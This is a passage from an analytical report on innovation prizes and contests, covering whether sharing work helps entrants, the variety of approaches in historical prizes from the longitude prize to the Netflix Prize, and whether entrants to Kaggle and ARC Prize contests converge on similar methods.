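Whether sharing helps depends largely on how much the early leader's approach can be improved. Suppose ten entrants each have time for six improvements, worth 5 points each. Approach A starts at 30 points, while approach B starts at 20 but could eventually reach 100.

If approach A can reach a score of 90, entrants who work alone on it get to 60, and those who work alone on approach B get to 50. If they all share their code and build on the current leading entry, they need only 12 of their 60 improvements to take A to 90. Sharing raises the best score by 30 points, even though nobody discovers how good B could be.

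Now suppose A can't go beyond 40. The sharing group reaches that score after two improvements. Anyone who then switches to B needs four improvements to match it, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. If everyone keeps trying to improve A, the best score stays at 40, whereas someone working alone on B would have reached 50.

The Innovation Growth Lab gives similar advice in its summary of Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment for policymakers. It says that sharing work in progress is likely to be more useful when an effective solution already exists. When there is no workable solution, it may be better to wait until the end to share, because that encourages people to test a wider variety of ideas. This is sensible, but the experiment covered only one problem, so it did not test the advice for problems with no workable solution.

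A sponsor may not know in advance whether the leading approach has much room to improve. Boudreau and Lakhani describe how aircraft designers pursued at least four approaches to landing gear before most of them settled on retractable wheels. Designers still gradually improve that approach. A contest could follow the same order, with independent work first and sharing later. The results from the group that kept its code hidden for a week are encouraging, since it tried almost as many approaches as the hidden-code group and achieved a better top score. But its best program was still well behind the shared-code group's, so delaying sharing may lower the top score.

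Entrants can also share work with a few partners instead of everyone. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Teamwork in Contests*, find that teamwork improves contest results, although only some partnerships are productive. They also find that people form more teams when competition is stronger. A partnership can combine two methods without leading every other entrant to adopt them. But if too many entrants join the same few teams, the sponsor will again have few independent attempts.

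A sponsor that wants entrants to share work throughout a contest may have to protect their reasons for taking part. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of the Human Genome Project, in which more than 1,000 scientists agreed to release genetic sequences within 24 hours of discovering them in return for stable, guaranteed funding. A prize entrant has no such guarantee and may lose the prize by giving useful work to a rival.

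The effects of sharing are much harder to predict in open-ended research. The TopCoder entrants had an automatic score within a two-week contest, and the logo designers could produce and revise a design in days. A researcher working on a new theory or a new way to test AI systems may need months to learn whether the idea is any good, and experts may disagree even then. In the meantime, others may see which idea the researcher chose but have little evidence about whether it works.

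An information cascade can form under these conditions. Neither the logo study nor the TopCoder experiment tested them, because participants in both could get feedback on their work during the contest. In open-ended research, publishing a list of popular approaches could do more harm than publishing code and scores did on TopCoder. A sponsor might do better to ask entrants to publish their early results, including failures, so that others can judge an approach by more than its popularity.

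## How varied were the entries to historical prizes?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between 75 minutes and two weeks, and in the TopCoder contest on gene sequences, experts could sort every program by method. Large technology prizes run for years, and their entries are much harder to sort, but records of what people proposed, built and tested give a rough idea of their variety. In several of the best-known cases, entrants proposed many more approaches than they tested.

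### The longitude prize

Navigators in the early eighteenth century had no reliable way to find their longitude at sea. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at a reference port can work out how far east or west the ship has sailed. But it was hard to know the port's time after weeks at sea.

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method for finding longitude at sea that was accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, with smaller rewards for less accurate methods. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage a clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day.

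Anyone could propose a method, and early ideas varied widely. William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, whose campaign helped create the longitude prize, wanted to anchor ships across the ocean and have them fire shells at fixed times. Others hoped to use the moons of Jupiter as a clock, or to map how far compass needles point away from true north. By the 1760s there were two serious contenders.

One was the lunar-distance method. The Moon moves across the stars by about its own width every hour, so a navigator can work out the time from its angle to a known star. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in that angle puts the longitude off by nearly half a degree, so the method needed very accurate predictions of the Moon's position. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced tables that were accurate enough in the 1750s.

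The other contender was a clock that would keep time at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent decades on three large clocks before he finished a much smaller watch in 1759. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch was off by about 39 seconds, a third of the error allowed.

Parliament had left the decision to a group of commissioners, later called the Board of Longitude, which included admirals, politicians and professors of astronomy and mathematics. Several knew far more about astronomy than about clocks. Isaac Newton had told Parliament in 1714 that nobody had made a watch that could withstand a ship's motion and changes in temperature. The Board's members preferred astronomy, but they still funded Harrison's approach with repeated advances from 1737 onwards.

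That preference became more important when they had to decide whether Harrison had won. Nevil Maskelyne, who had tested lunar distances on the Barbados expedition, became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and so joined the Board. The Board offered Harrison half the reward if he explained how the watch worked, and the other half only if other makers could copy it. Harrison waited until 1773 for a partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*).

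The Board reasonably argued that a single watch that took years to make was of little use to a navy. The first copy took another watchmaker more than two years and cost £450. But Maskelyne was judging a rival to the method he was promoting. Such conflicts of interest are common in judged contests, because the people best qualified to assess solutions to a difficult problem usually have a favourite way to solve it, and outsiders who expect this may not enter.

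Navigators kept using lunar distances for decades after Harrison was paid, because tables were much cheaper than watches and could be used to check them. The Board gave £3,000 to Mayer's widow, and from 1767 Maskelyne's *Nautical Almanac* supplied the predictions navigators needed. Later watchmakers brought down the price of timekeepers with simpler mechanisms than Harrison's. Because the Board had paid for both approaches, sailors had a cheap method to use until then.

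### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England left much better records. It held a show in a different town almost every year and offered prizes for new farm machines, usually announced a year ahead. 15,032 inventions competed between 1839 and 1939, and 1,986 won awards. Members entered free. Others paid five shillings per entry, but the society refunded the fee if the machine was genuinely new, even if it didn't work. Established manufacturers complained about the newcomers this attracted.

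On average, a cash prize was about a third of the price of one winning machine, and manufacturers said that even winners did not recover their expenses. Manufacturers also competed for the right to advertise the society's approval.

Brunt and colleagues compared the number of entrants in each category of machine as the prizes changed from year to year. Doubling the total prize money increased entrants by about 7%, even less than in most of the modern contests discussed earlier. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value constant increased entrants by about a quarter, whereas raising the average value had little effect or slightly reduced entry.

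Medals appeared to attract more entrants than money did. Each additional silver medal was associated with about 9% more entrants in a category, and each additional gold medal with 53% more. But the society announced only 16 gold medals in the data and often offered cash in the same categories. In one version of the analysis that also accounts for prize money, the gold medal's effect falls to about 22% and could be due to chance.

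The society might also have chosen categories in which inventors were already busy, but from 1856 to 1872 it rotated the main prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Prizes still attracted entrants in those years, and the estimated effect of a gold medal was larger. Inventors also had more time to prepare, which may explain part of the difference.

Brunt and colleagues found no reliable sign that prizes caused inventors to switch to a different category of machine. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation period, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of them switched categories. The prizes seem to have increased patenting during these years, even among inventors who never entered, so they may not simply have drawn inventors away from other work.

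The researchers' counts of entries and patents don't measure variety of approach, since forty reaping machines with the same cutting mechanism would count the same as forty different designs. A few details suggest the society was open to unfamiliar ideas. In 1856 it offered £500 for a steam-powered machine that could economically replace "the plough or the spade", and it didn't require any particular mechanism. John Fowler won in 1858 with an engine that pulled a plough across the field by cable, while other inventors of the period tried engines that drove over the soil themselves.

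Judges could also reward inventions that nobody had asked for. The society announced 205 silver medals but awarded 498, giving the extra ones to machines the judges chose to recognise at the show. A sponsor that pays only for its stated goal may miss such inventions.

Losing designs could still influence later ones. Inventors could inspect large manufacturers' machines, the public could see the exhibits, and the society's journal published detailed reports of the trials. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal because none of the machines, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, could bind sheaves of grain well enough. They awarded it the following year to an improved McCormick machine. Showing the machines openly and publishing the trial reports helped good designs spread, and probably made later entries more alike.

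### The Ansari X Prize

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation, an American non-profit, announced a $10 million prize for the first private team to fly a reusable spacecraft to an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. The spacecraft had to carry a pilot and have room for two passengers. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered, according to *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011), which is based on documents, questionnaires and interviews. The foundation wanted a prize large enough to interest entrepreneurs but too small to attract the big aerospace companies.

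Martin and Law (2002), in *Suborbital Reusable Launch Vehicles and Applicable Markets*, surveyed spacecraft that were in development at the time. Ten of them belonged to X Prize teams, and their designs differed a great deal:

| How the craft would take off | X Prize designs | Some differences among them |
|---|---|---|
| From a runway | 4 | planned weights from 9,900 to 136,000 lb; one was a converted business jet |
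| With help from another aircraft | 2 | one used liquid or other developed propellants, the other a solid-fuel rocket |
| Vertically | 4 | landing by rocket, rotor blades, or parachutes with different inflatable devices |

The survey left out SpaceShipOne, the eventual winner, which the company Scaled Composites was building in secret. An aeroplane carried it to high altitude before its rocket fired, and its wings pivoted to slow its return through the atmosphere. The Canadian da Vinci Project planned to launch its rocket from a balloon. But Machine Design's *The X Prize is up for grabs 100 kilometers up* reports that da Vinci and other contestants planned to slow their descent in a similar way, with inflatable devices.

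The number of registered designs greatly exaggerates how many approaches the prize tested. Kay found that only three of the 26 teams made any kind of test flight, two scheduled an attempt to win, and one made the attempt. Registering was cheap compared with building a spacecraft. HowStuffWorks' *Behind the X Prize* says it required a $1,000 fee and a detailed description of the vehicle and mission.

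Cost probably explains much of the difference. Nine of the ten X Prize teams in Martin and Law's survey estimated their development costs. Armadillo Aerospace gave the lowest estimate, $1 million. Bristol Spaceplanes gave the highest, expecting to spend $50 million to $100 million on a prototype and another $200 million to $300 million on a fully operational vehicle. Only three estimates were clearly below the $10 million prize. The developers made these estimates themselves using different assumptions, and the lowest may have been unrealistic. Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the prize, with backing from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

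Estimates of total spending by all the teams also differ. A foundation spokesman quoted by Scientific American put it at a little over $60 million, while Kay cites the foundation's figure of more than $100 million. The winner accounted for a large share on either estimate, so total spending of several times the prize's value does not mean that the sponsor got several equally serious attempts.

In 2005, a year after SpaceShipOne won, Snelson's *X Prize losers* followed up the losing teams. The foundation's chairman thought that eight or ten were still active. TGV Rockets had not flown to space but had won a US defence contract worth roughly as much as the prize. Kelly Space & Technology had gone bankrupt, although it had demonstrated its idea of towing a rocket plane to launch altitude. Two partners from another losing team had contributed navigation systems to SpaceShipOne. Other plausible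 designs had stalled for lack of money.

After SpaceShipOne won, some of the industry continued to pursue other designs. The da Vinci team had switched to a winged space plane, possibly to follow the winner, but others kept their original approaches. Armadillo Aerospace, for example, continued to work on a rocket that would take off and land vertically. *U.S. Commercial Suborbital Vehicles and Spaceports*, a later publication from the US Federal Aviation Administration, still describes vertical, runway and carrier-aircraft launches.

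### The DARPA Grand Challenges

The US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile desert course within a time limit. DARPA chose 15 finalists from 104 applicants after reviewing technical papers and videos, visiting teams and holding qualifying tests. None finished the course, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled just over seven miles.

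DARPA doubled the prize for a second contest in 2005, and applications rose to 195. The first race had also generated publicity and shown that nobody was close to winning, so the larger prize does not explain the whole increase. Of the 23 finalists, all but one travelled farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. Five completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

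The entrants included universities, companies, hobbyists and high schools. Vehicles in the 2004 final ranged from a motorcycle that had to balance itself to a six-wheeled military truck. In 2005 most entrants used cars, pickups or other conventional four-wheeled vehicles, and the motorcycle did not reach the final.

The teams' approaches were more similar than their vehicles. DARPA gave teams a list of nearly 3,000 satellite-navigation points shortly before the 2005 race. A typical vehicle followed these points, used lasers or cameras to find obstacles, and calculated a safe path. Teams divided the task this way partly because DARPA's list gave them a rough route and left them to work out how to avoid hazards.

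The teams' technical reports show important differences in how they did this. Sebastian Thrun and colleagues, in their 2006 account of Stanley, describe roof-mounted lasers that could map the ground reliably to a little over 20 metres. Beyond that range, Stanley used a camera and continually learned what drivable ground looked like from areas already classified as safe using the lasers, which let it drive faster. The team also used recordings of human driving to tune how the car recognised obstacles and chose its speed.

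Carnegie Mellon's team relied more on preparation. After the team received the route, people and computers used detailed maps and images to plan the vehicles' path and speed before the start. Each of its two vehicles also carried a laser scanner on a stabilised mount that could point towards upcoming turns. They finished about 11 and 20 minutes behind Stanley, so the race did not show that either approach was much better.

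Princeton University's finalist was more unusual, because it detected obstacles with a pair of cameras and no lasers. A software error stopped it after about ten miles. That result shows the team's program was unreliable, but not whether cameras alone could have worked. A sponsor who looks only at final positions may reject a promising approach because of poor execution.

Another losing design became influential. David Hall, whose company made audio equipment, entered a truck with cameras in 2004 and replaced them in 2005 with a spinning unit with 64 lasers. The truck did not finish, but his company, Velodyne, sold the sensor to other teams. Five of the six vehicles that finished DARPA's 2007 contest for driving in traffic used it. The contests therefore produced a new approach, and teams quickly converged on it.

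Kay notes that when entrants return to a contest over several years, they tend to work on "converging solutions", which makes the results more predictable. This suited DARPA, which wanted working vehicles. DARPA also kept some smaller teams in the 2007 contest by offering up to $1 million in advance funding to each of 11 qualified entrants, which reduced the advantage of wealthier teams.

### The Netflix Prize

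In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million past ratings and scored predictions on ratings that entrants could not see. A public leaderboard showed each team's best result. By the end, more than 41,000 teams from 186 countries had registered, although only 5,169 had submitted valid predictions.

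Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Its own system had an error of about 0.95 stars, and the target was about 0.86.

Entrants began with several different approaches. Some used neighbourhood methods, which predict a rating from the ratings given to similar films or by similar customers. Some used matrix factorisation, which represents every customer and film by a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a customer's list with a film's list reproduces the known ratings. Others used restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network. An entrant using the name Simon Funk published a simple form of matrix factorisation on his blog in December 2006, and many teams adopted it.

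Teams soon found that they could do better by blending methods. Suppose two methods have the same error e, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The error of their average is

e · √((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging the predictions of two equally accurate models doesn't reduce the error if their mistakes are identical, but it reduces the error by about 2.5% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.9, which is substantial when the target is 10%. An unfamiliar method can therefore improve a blend even if it is no more accurate than the methods already in it.

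BellKor, a team from AT&T, won a $50,000 progress prize from Netflix in 2007 for an 8.43% improvement. Its solution blended 107 sets of predictions. In its report, the team advised others to look for substantially different approaches instead of endlessly refining one. Netflix required winners of progress prizes to describe their methods publicly, which let rivals adopt them.

Progress slowed, and teams began to merge. BellKor joined an Austrian team, BigChaos, and together they reached 9.44% in 2008. They then joined Pragmatic Theory, two engineers from Montreal who had no previous experience with recommendation systems. In June 2009 the combined team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed 10%, which started a final 30 days for anyone to try to beat it.

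The rules gave teams near the target a strong reason to merge. A team at 9.5% might never win the main prize alone, but two such teams might pass 10% together if their methods made different mistakes. Half of $1 million was worth more to each than a small chance of the whole. Many of the remaining teams therefore formed a group called The Ensemble and blended their predictions as well.

The top two teams in the Netflix Prize tied on the final hidden data, each with a 10.06% improvement over Netflix's own system. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. Both teams had blended hundreds of predictions from largely the same families of methods. Entrants had converged on blending, which worked because the methods within each blend differed.

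Netflix used much less of this work than the prize suggests. In a 2012 company blog post, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on its recommendations, wrote that Netflix had adopted two methods from the 2007 progress-prize solution: matrix factorisation, with an error of 0.8914, and restricted Boltzmann machines, with an error of 0.8990. Blending the two reduced the error to 0.88. If the blend was close to a simple average, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.93 between their mistakes, so even modest differences between the methods helped reduce the error.

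The company did not adopt the final winning blend. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running the blend, and the business was moving from DVDs by mail to streaming, where ratings mattered less. The contest rewarded accuracy on a fixed set of ratings but not simplicity or speed. A sponsor that wants a usable system may prefer a slightly less accurate method that one small team can maintain.

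### Comparing the five prizes

| Prize | Money and entrants' costs | Openness to outsiders | What rivals could see | Variety early | Variety late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | a large reward, but decades of work | open, with specialist judges | proposals and some trials | wide | two main methods |
| Royal Agricultural Society | about a third of the price of one machine | open for a small fee | machines and published trial reports | not measured | not measured |
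| Ansari X Prize | a third of the winner's costs | open to privately funded teams | publicity and some test results | wide on paper | one team attempted to win |
| DARPA Grand Challenges | meant to cover part of the costs | universities, companies and hobbyists | the first race and technical reports | varied vehicles and sensors | broadly similar systems, different sensing and planning |
| Netflix Prize | $1 million for up to three years' work | anyone eligible with a computer | live scores and published methods | several families of methods | blends of the same families |

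Prize size does not explain the pattern well. Ansari teams proposed widely different designs, but most could not afford to build them. Netflix entrants could test many approaches for much less money. *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science*, a 1999 National Research Council report, argues that a prize must be larger when its goal is further from existing markets and entrants' abilities. On this view, $10 million can be a small prize for a spacecraft, while $1 million is a large one for software.

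Convergence seems more closely related to how much teams could see of one another's work. Netflix teams could copy a published method within days and immediately see whether it improved their scores. DARPA teams could learn from the first race before they entered the second. X Prize teams knew less about one another, although some were surprisingly open. AVweb's *X Prize Contenders Forge Onward* reports that Armadillo announced on its website that it had destroyed a $35,000 rocket in a test.

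But the contests also differed in how hard it was to change approach. A Netflix team could add a new method to its blend and keep all its earlier work, whereas a team building a winged spacecraft could not easily turn it into a balloon-launched rocket. X Prize designs might therefore have remained different even if every team had published its plans. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of visibility from those of the problem, the rules and the difficulty of changing approach.

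The rules also affected how varied the entries could be. Kay observes that a loosely defined challenge encourages different solutions but makes the result harder to predict, while detailed specifications focus the work and reduce variety. The X Prize specified a flight and let teams choose almost everything else. Netflix supplied the data and the measure of success, which made entries easy to compare but excluded ideas that didn't involve predicting ratings, such as improving the way customers found films.

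### The prizes that people forget

Famous prizes are a poor sample of all prizes, because a prize that attracts nobody leaves few designs to study and little reason to write its history. Even the record of the longitude prize is incomplete. The surviving accounts centre on Harrison because he succeeded, and nobody can reliably count the proposals from the first 23 years because the Board has no recorded meeting before 1737.

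Researchers can make this problem worse by choosing successful cases. Kay studied the Ansari and DARPA prizes and a NASA lunar lander contest, partly because they were widely seen as successes. Studying successes is a sensible way to find useful practices, but it can't show how often similar prizes would fail. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists the frequent failure of historical prizes among the limitations in its review.

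The Royal Agricultural Society data are less vulnerable because they cover nearly a century of competitions, including those in which judges withheld awards. But they come from one unusually long-lived society, and the prize schedules for seven years are missing. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) describes the evidence on prizes as still emerging, even though the organisation promotes them.

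Selective records can also distort estimates of variety. Suppose ten sponsors each offer a prize, and seven of the contests attract only a few similar entries and produce no winner. If historians write only about the other three, which drew varied entries, prizes will appear to attract many approaches even though most did not. Estimates could also be too low if the winning design receives so much attention that nobody preserves the losing ones. To measure how much variety prizes usually produce, researchers would need records of every prize announced and every approach that entrants seriously tried.

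## Do entrants to machine-learning contests converge on similar methods?

Entrants to machine-learning contests write increasingly similar code, but it is less clear whether their approaches are also becoming more similar. The highest scorers in a contest often share an approach, partly because many start from the same published solution or freely available model. Kaggle makes much of its entrants' code public, so researchers can study these similarities on a far larger scale than was possible with earlier prizes.

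### Has code on Kaggle become more alike?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines whether entries to Kaggle contests became more alike after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many programmers began using AI to write code. It covers 61,565 programs that 28,926 people published during 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

Burtch compares programs in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, counts the terms and pairs of adjacent terms in each program and gives more weight to rarer ones. This measures wording, so programs with the same variable names look similar. The second is an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a neural network produces for each program. Voyage AI trained the network to find code that does a similar job, so programs that share an approach should get similar lists even if their wording differs.

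To check this, Burtch wrote 25 artificial programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five styles of naming variables. A distance of 0 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and a distance of 1 means they are unrelated.

| Average distance between programs with | Wording measure | Approach measure |
|---|---|---|
| the same method but different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
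| different methods but the same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Burtch then summarises each contest with two figures. One is the average distance between entrants' programs. The other, the effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the programs vary in. If p_k is the share of the variation that lies along direction k, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

The effective rank is 4 when variation is spread evenly across four directions. If 97% of the variation lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, the effective rank is about 1.2.

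The final step is an interrupted time series, which fits a straight line to the contests before ChatGPT's release and lets both the level and the slope change afterwards:

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Post + β₃(t × Post)

Here t is the number of months since the release, and Post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient of most interest is β₃, which measures the change in the monthly trend.

| | Level at release, projected from the earlier trend | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
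|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: average distance | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Approach: average distance | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Wording: effective rank | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Approach: effective rank | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

Wording clearly became more similar. Over 43 months, these estimates add up to a fall of about 0.07 in average distance and 7 in effective rank, compared with the earlier trend. Neither measure of approach changed significantly.

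Approaches may still have become less varied. The interval for average distance includes a monthly fall of 0.0021, which is faster than the estimated fall for wording. The effective rank is more reassuring, because even the lower end of its interval implies a loss of less than one direction out of 25 over the whole period.

Burtch also compares separate parts of the code. Variable names, library names and the commands that load or plot data became more alike, but the commands that call machine-learning algorithms did not become significantly more alike. This result doesn't depend on the embedding, and it is closer to a comparison of the methods themselves. The most unusually worded programs also stayed about as unusual as before, which helps a sponsor who hopes that an unusual entry will turn out to be the best.

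People who were already competing before ChatGPT show the same pattern, so an influx of newcomers who rely on AI doesn't explain it.

The paper's title comes from its most striking example. Programs that use random numbers often set an arbitrary starting value, or seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and two entrants who do so may have nothing else in common. The share of seeded programs using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards, reaching 91.9% in May 2026.

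### What the comparison leaves out

Burtch's study mainly tracks change over time. It gives good evidence on whether entrants' approaches converged as AI tools came into use, but it has no standard for judging how similar those approaches were to begin with. If most entrants to a typical contest shared an approach in 2019 and still did in 2026, the trend would be flat.

Burtch also excludes near duplicates and programs that entrants created with Kaggle's copying button. This makes sense for a study of AI's influence, but it removes the most direct form of herding, so approaches among all entrants were probably more alike than these figures suggest. The share of copied programs rose until 2023 and then began to fall.

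The data include only code that people chose to publish before the deadline. A team with a valuable new idea has good reason to keep it private until the contest ends, so the sample may miss some of the most original work. The share of entrants who publish has been fairly steady since mid-2022, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the trends, but leading teams may still differ from the entrants who publish.

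The embedding also measures approach only indirectly. It separated five clearly different methods in the artificial programs, but real entrants may differ in subtler ways, such as how they divide up a problem. A second embedding from another company gave similar results, though both could miss the same differences. Small differences could still matter, and Burtch finds that contests with more similar code had larger falls from public to private scores.

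### Which tools do winners use?

Bönisch and Losaria examined 4,419 entrants' descriptions of their own solutions, mostly by high-ranking teams. They used a language model to list every technology each description mentions. Their report was written for a Kaggle hackathon and was not peer-reviewed.

The most common methods in machine-learning contests include EfficientNet (a neural network for images), LightGBM (which combines many decision trees) and data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones). Combining several models is also popular, as it was in the Netflix Prize.

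Entrants' favourite tools have changed over time. XGBoost, another program that combines decision trees, dominated from 2015 to 2017, after which many entrants switched to LightGBM. Use of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, grew quickly from 2020. Entrants can therefore converge on a tool for a few years and then abandon it at around the same time, although part of the change reflects the kinds of problem sponsors posed.

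Bönisch and Losaria conclude that entrants are not converging on one dominant technology. They base this on entropy, which measures how evenly mentions are spread across technologies, and convert it into an "effective number" of technologies. In 2021, for example, the mix was as varied as if entrants had mentioned about 500 technologies equally often.

This measure can't show whether entrants differ from one another. If ten teams all use the same ten tools, each tool gets ten mentions and the effective number is ten. The effective number is also ten if each team uses a single tool that no other team uses, because each of the ten tools then gets one mention.

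The yearly figures can also rise simply because Kaggle hosts more kinds of contest or people write longer accounts. The list mixes basic methods with routine techniques that almost any approach might use, such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. The study shows which tools are popular and how quickly fashions change, but comparing each team's list with those of its rivals in the same contest would be a better test of convergence.

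### Entry to the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize allows a closer look because its sponsor has run it for several years and publishes the winners' methods. Each puzzle in the contest shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In both 2024 and 2025, most of the $1 million on offer was for a grand prize that nobody won. ARC Prize (2024) and ARC Prize (2025) report these results:

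| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, which is harder |
| Grand prize (not awarded) | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Paid for top scores | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Paid for papers | $87,500 | $87,500 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 |
| Submissions | 17,789 | 15,154 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 |
| Winning score | 53.5% | 24.03% |

The grand prize rose by 17%, but the number of teams rose by less than 2%. This small rise is unsurprising, since the earlier estimate for Kaggle implies that a prize increase of this size would bring only about 3% more submissions. The harder puzzles may also have discouraged some people from entering.

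The number of papers nearly doubled, although the sponsor paid the same amount for them in both years. *ARC Prize 2025* interprets the increase as growing research interest in this kind of reasoning.

In 2026 the sponsor offered $2 million across three tracks, including $700,000 for ARC-AGI-2 and $850,000 for the new ARC-AGI-3. Case and Danger reported their combined score before the contest ended. According to a press release from the winners of the ARC-AGI-2 track, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), 3,543 teams entered ARC-AGI-2 and 4,923 entered ARC-AGI-3.

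The ARC-AGI-2 track therefore had about 2.4 times as many teams as in 2025. Larger prizes may have attracted some of them, but not every prize grew. The reward for passing 85% fell from $700,000 to a $150,000 bonus. The rest of the track's $700,000 total was split equally between top scores ($275,000, up from $50,000 in 2025) and the best written account of a solution ($275,000). A team that doubts it can reach 85% will care much more about these two prizes than about the bonus. But entrants in 2026 could also start from the published 2025 solutions and use better free models, so a competitive entry was probably easier to produce.

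### Do high scores and good papers come from the same methods?

The best-scoring teams in 2025 used similar methods. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the top three entries as continued progress in test-time training and in combining models. In test-time training, a neural network already trained on many puzzles is trained further on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, came first with test-time training and many artificial training puzzles. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second after switching to a language model that fills in hidden parts of the grid and repeatedly revises its answer. MindsAI came third with a heavily engineered version of test-time training.

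The paper prizes went to a wider range of approaches. The top paper introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its answer in repeated passes. It has only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while NVARC used a model with 4 billion, according to NVIDIA (2025). The second-place team had a language model write programs to solve the puzzles, improve them over many rounds, and learn from its own attempts. The third-place system, CompressARC, trains a network from scratch on each puzzle by looking for the shortest description of that puzzle. One runner-up used cellular automata, in which each square of a grid repeatedly updates according to its neighbours.

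These unusual methods scored much lower than the winners. The Tiny Recursive Model reached about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and CompressARC about 4%, compared with 24.03% for NVARC, although these scores may not come from the same set of puzzles. A contest that rewarded only scores would have paid their developers little or nothing.

The paper prizes could reward them because judges gave equal weight to six criteria, each scored out of 5: accuracy, novelty, how widely the method applies, how much it helps others reach 85%, how well the paper explains why the method works, and how completely it describes the entry. A paper with 1 point for accuracy and 5 for novelty therefore did as well as one with the reverse.

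Judges who reward novelty will choose unusual methods, so the winning papers are weak evidence of how common such methods were among the 1,455 teams. But they show that some entrants were working on alternatives while the leaders refined test-time training.

How much entrants converge also depends on how finely one classifies their methods. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the year's defining theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a possible solution using feedback. The term covers both test-time training and the search for programs that solve a puzzle. Under this broad classification, nearly all the winners did the same thing, but an engineer deciding what to build would see several different approaches.

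Even entrants with the same basic approach may solve different problems. ARC Prize reports that the teams in the first contest on these puzzles, in 2020, all used some form of brute-force program search, which tries very many combinations of simple operations. Together they solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, while the best single system before the 2024 contest solved only 33%. The 2020 teams therefore differed considerably in which puzzles they solved, although some puzzles may have been solved simply because so many teams tried.

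### How much did entrants reuse?

ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, so later entrants can build on it. NVARC's winning 2025 entry extended the ARChitects' 2024 solution. It also included parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 paper prize and was based on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In 2026, Case and Danger combined NVARC's solution with their own rule-searching program.

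In this sequence, entrants sometimes combined approaches by reusing methods. The Tiny Recursive Model was too weak to win on its own but contributed to the winning entry. A sponsor could therefore benefit from paying for an unusual method even if a more conventional team finishes first.

The first milestone prizes for ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar games, are a clearer case of convergence. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three leading entries at the end of June. The winner, from Tufa Labs, treated each game as a programming problem, and its language model wrote and ran code to decide what to do. ARC Prize calls it a spiritual successor to Stochastic Goose, the Tufa Labs entry that won the 2025 preview contest.

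The entries in second and third place were nearly the same. Both teams started from the official template and used the same language model, Gemma-4-31B. Both systems received images of the game, kept a running record of what they had learned, and returned their next moves in a fixed format. The third-placed team added a step that generated several possible moves and chose between them, but switched it off in its best-scoring run.

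The shared template probably explains much of this similarity. It gave both entrants a working system, and changing the language model was much easier than designing a new approach. ARC Prize tells newcomers that the fastest way to start is to copy a template or a winning entry. This advice probably helps more people take part, but it also influences which method they try first. The sponsor could reduce that influence by publishing several templates based on different approaches, provided each was good enough to attract users.

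The milestone prizes also mean teams share solutions during the contest. In the TopCoder experiment on gene sequences, people who began sharing halfway through tried almost as many approaches as those who never shared. An ARC entrant who has spent three months on a method may likewise be less willing to drop it for a winning solution than if they had seen that solution on the first day.

### What do the rules keep out?

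The requirement to publish can prevent the highest-scoring entrant from winning. In 2024, MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but could not win because it chose not to release its code. ARC Prize heard of at least seven well-funded start-ups that changed their plans to work on the puzzles, and acknowledged that its rules did not suit such companies. A company that expects to sell its method may lose more by publishing it than it could gain from a $25,000 first prize. MindsAI did publish in 2025, when it came third.

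Entrants to *ARC Prize 2025* can't use the internet during scoring, which excludes commercial models that run on their developers' computers. The competition page values the computing available to each entry at about $50. The contest can therefore show variety only among methods that are cheap, self-contained and open to everyone.

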